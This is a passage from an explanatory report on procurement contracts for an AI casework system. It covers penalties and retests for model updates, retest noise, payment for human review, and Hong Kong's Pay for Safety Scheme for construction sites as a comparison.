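Carril and colleagues also used a model to estimate the effects of other publicity rules. Buyers should advertise almost everything when the products are simple but little when they are complex, because for complex products the extra overruns cost more than the lower prices save. Adjusting the rule to complexity would cut costs by about 1.5%, or $104m a year.

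The casework system is a complex purchase, but the agency shouldn't conclude that it needs fewer bidders. The US contracts were tiny, the study measured overruns and delays rather than safety, and the buyers had no quality score they could use to exclude weak firms. In the earlier example with two bidders, a third was worth about €82,000 to the agency, but that figure depends on the agency being able to check the safety it was buying. When much of the quality is unscored, another bidder is worth less and may even do harm. It would make sense to advertise the tender widely and use entry conditions to remove suppliers with no experience of running such a system.

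### Penalties and retests when the model changes

Even if the buyer chooses an AI supplier with a safe system, the supplier can change that system after the award. Suppose the casework contract lasts four years, the supplier releases a new version every month, and it must pay the refund described earlier, €60,000 for each safety mark below its promise. That sum covers all 48 months, so a version that scores one mark too low for one month should cost the supplier €1,250.

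A penalty of this kind works only if the agency finds out that safeguards have weakened. A duty to report this, like the one in GSA's clause, helps when the supplier knows what has changed. The agency has to retest to detect other changes. At the marking costs used earlier, having two people mark 400 cases for one supplier would cost €12,000, so doing this for 48 versions would cost €576,000, or 3.8% of the price ceiling. A cheaper approach is to run an automated test on every version and have people mark the cases only when the automated results shift or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

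Retests are also noisy. If a system passes 90% of cases in the long run, its result on 400 random cases will typically be off by about 1.5 points. The original test and a retest will typically differ by about 2.1 points, even if nothing has changed. Suppose each point is worth one mark and the supplier pays for every fall but earns nothing for a rise. The supplier of an unchanged system would then pay about €51,000 in refunds over the contract, and bidders would add that to their prices. The winner is also more likely than the other bidders to have been lucky in the original test, so its later results will tend to be lower. The agency could pay for rises as well as charge for falls, or charge only for falls of more than about four marks.

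Rewarding suppliers for beating their promises without penalising them for falling short would be a mistake. In the tanker tender, the draft contract penalised the winner if its aircraft burned more fuel than it had promised. According to Gertler, the final version instead offered an incentive for burning less. With only a bonus, a bidder can promise very low fuel use to improve its adjusted price, and lose only the bonus if it misses the target.

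Heavy penalties can also attract suppliers that are likely to default. A supplier that would go bankrupt rather than pay a large refund can ignore part of the risk when it sets its price. Lopomo and colleagues describe several studies in which the bidders most likely to default bid the most aggressively. The casework agency could hold back a share of each payment until the supplier passes the retests, so that it doesn't have to recover money from a bankrupt company.

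To stop a bad version before applicants encounter it, the agency could require the supplier to keep the old version running until the new one has passed testing. But some updates fix security holes, and waiting two weeks for a test could be more dangerous than installing the update untested. The contract could allow urgent fixes immediately, provided that the agency can test them within a few days and return to the old version if they fail.

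### Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme

Retesting the model doesn't show whether the supplier still employs the people it promised. Hong Kong had a similar problem with building sites. Contractors had to include safety costs in their bids, so those that budgeted properly for safety could lose to those that didn't. In 1996 the government began excluding part of these costs from the price competition.

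Under the Pay for Safety Scheme, the client lists safety items in the tender and sets a price for each. Every bidder receives the same list with the same prices, so nobody can win by spending less on them. The items usually come to between 0.5% and 2% of the project's cost, according to the Construction Industry Council (2012). They include safety plans, safety officers, training and committee meetings. The largest share goes to weekly joint inspections by the client and the contractor. If the contractor doesn't fix the problems found in an inspection by the agreed deadline, it isn't paid for that week's inspection.

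Payment depends on what the contractor does rather than how many accidents it reports, so the scheme gives it no direct reason to hide injuries. However, a contractor can hold every meeting on the list and still run a dangerous site.

Accidents fell sharply in the years after the scheme began. The Hong Kong government's *Construction accidents decrease* (2006) gives these rates:

| Accidents per 1,000 workers | 1999 | 2005 | Change |
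|---|---|---|---|
| Public works contracts | 56 | 17 | −70% |
| Whole construction industry | 198 | 57 | −71% |

Public works sites were much safer than average, but the whole industry improved just as quickly. Public works sites were also already much safer before most contracts joined the scheme. *Land, Public Works and Utilities*, from a government yearbook, reports that their accident rate was less than 30% of the industry average when only 95 contracts had joined. These figures don't show that the scheme caused the improvement, but they don't rule it out, because the public housing authority adopted its own version in 2000 and contractors may have taken better habits to their private sites.

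A government review found that contracts in the Pay for Safety Scheme generally had better safety performance than contracts outside it for similar work, according to Chan, Chan and Choi (2010), in *An empirical survey of the benefits of implementing Pay for Safety Scheme*. Their paper doesn't say how large the difference was. They also surveyed 145 people from clients and contractors who had worked under the scheme. Respondents ranked more training and greater safety awareness as its main benefits, and put fewer accidents seventh out of nine. On average they still agreed that the scheme reduced accidents, though contractors were less positive about the scheme than clients were.

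Between 1998 and 2007, the construction industry's accident rate fell by 76% but its fatality rate fell by only 47%. Part of the gap may come from under-reporting of injuries, which are much easier to hide than deaths. Another possible reason is that training and meetings do more to prevent cuts and falls from ladders than to prevent crane collapses. The Construction Industry Council's *Sample Specification* for a newer incentive payment scheme still describes the fatality rate as relatively high.

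### Combining the remedies for AI

The casework agency could treat human review of the agent's work the same way. Review costs about €400,000 over the contract, or roughly €8,300 a month. The agency would tell every bidder to leave this cost out of the price, and would pay it separately for each month in which it could confirm from the logs that reviewers had done the work. A bidder could no longer undercut the others by planning to skip review.

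The payment has to cover the supplier's cost of review. If review costs €10,000 a month, the supplier saves money by skipping it and losing the €8,300 payment. The agency should therefore set the payment slightly high. This may not cost the agency much, because suppliers that expect a profit on review can afford to bid less for everything else. But a fixed payment gives suppliers no reason to review better than the contract requires, and it has no effect on safety training that the developer finished before the tender.

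Suppose that two years into the contract, the supplier considers two ways to save money. It could switch to a cheaper model, which would save €400,000 over the remaining two years and lower its safety score by 15 marks. Or it could stop half of the human reviews, which would save €100,000 and wouldn't show up in a test of the model. The table shows what it would gain or lose on average:

| Terms of the contract | Cheaper model | Half the reviews |
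|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +€400,000 | +€100,000 |
| Refund for lost marks, with a one-in-three chance that the agency notices | +€250,000 | +€100,000 |
| Refund for lost marks, with every version retested | −€50,000 | +€100,000 |
| Monthly payment for complete reviews only | +€400,000 | −€100,000 |

The agency needs both the retests and the monthly payment to keep the supplier from gaining by either saving. The refund for the cheaper model exceeds the saving by only €50,000, so the supplier could still gain by switching to an even cheaper one. The agency should be willing to accept that switch if €60,000 is the full value of a mark, including the harm to applicants, and the refund also compensates the applicants.

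None of these terms covers conduct that the agency notices but can't prove, such as slow, evasive answers to questions about failures. To discourage such conduct, the agency can use the prospect of future contracts. *Public procurement with unverifiable quality* models a buyer that holds repeated tenders and handicaps suppliers that delivered poor quality in earlier ones. The threat can lead suppliers to provide the best level of quality even though no court could enforce it. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2017), in *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick*, find that a buyer can achieve something similar through how it sets its price ceiling from one tender to the next.

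Both models assume that the same buyer and suppliers meet in repeated tenders. An agency that buys one casework system every four years can't threaten suppliers much by itself, so other agencies would have to apply the handicap too. Unlike a past-performance score based on audits, the handicap would depend on a judgement that the supplier can't easily check. An official could use it to punish a company for other reasons, and a supplier that expected this might not bid.
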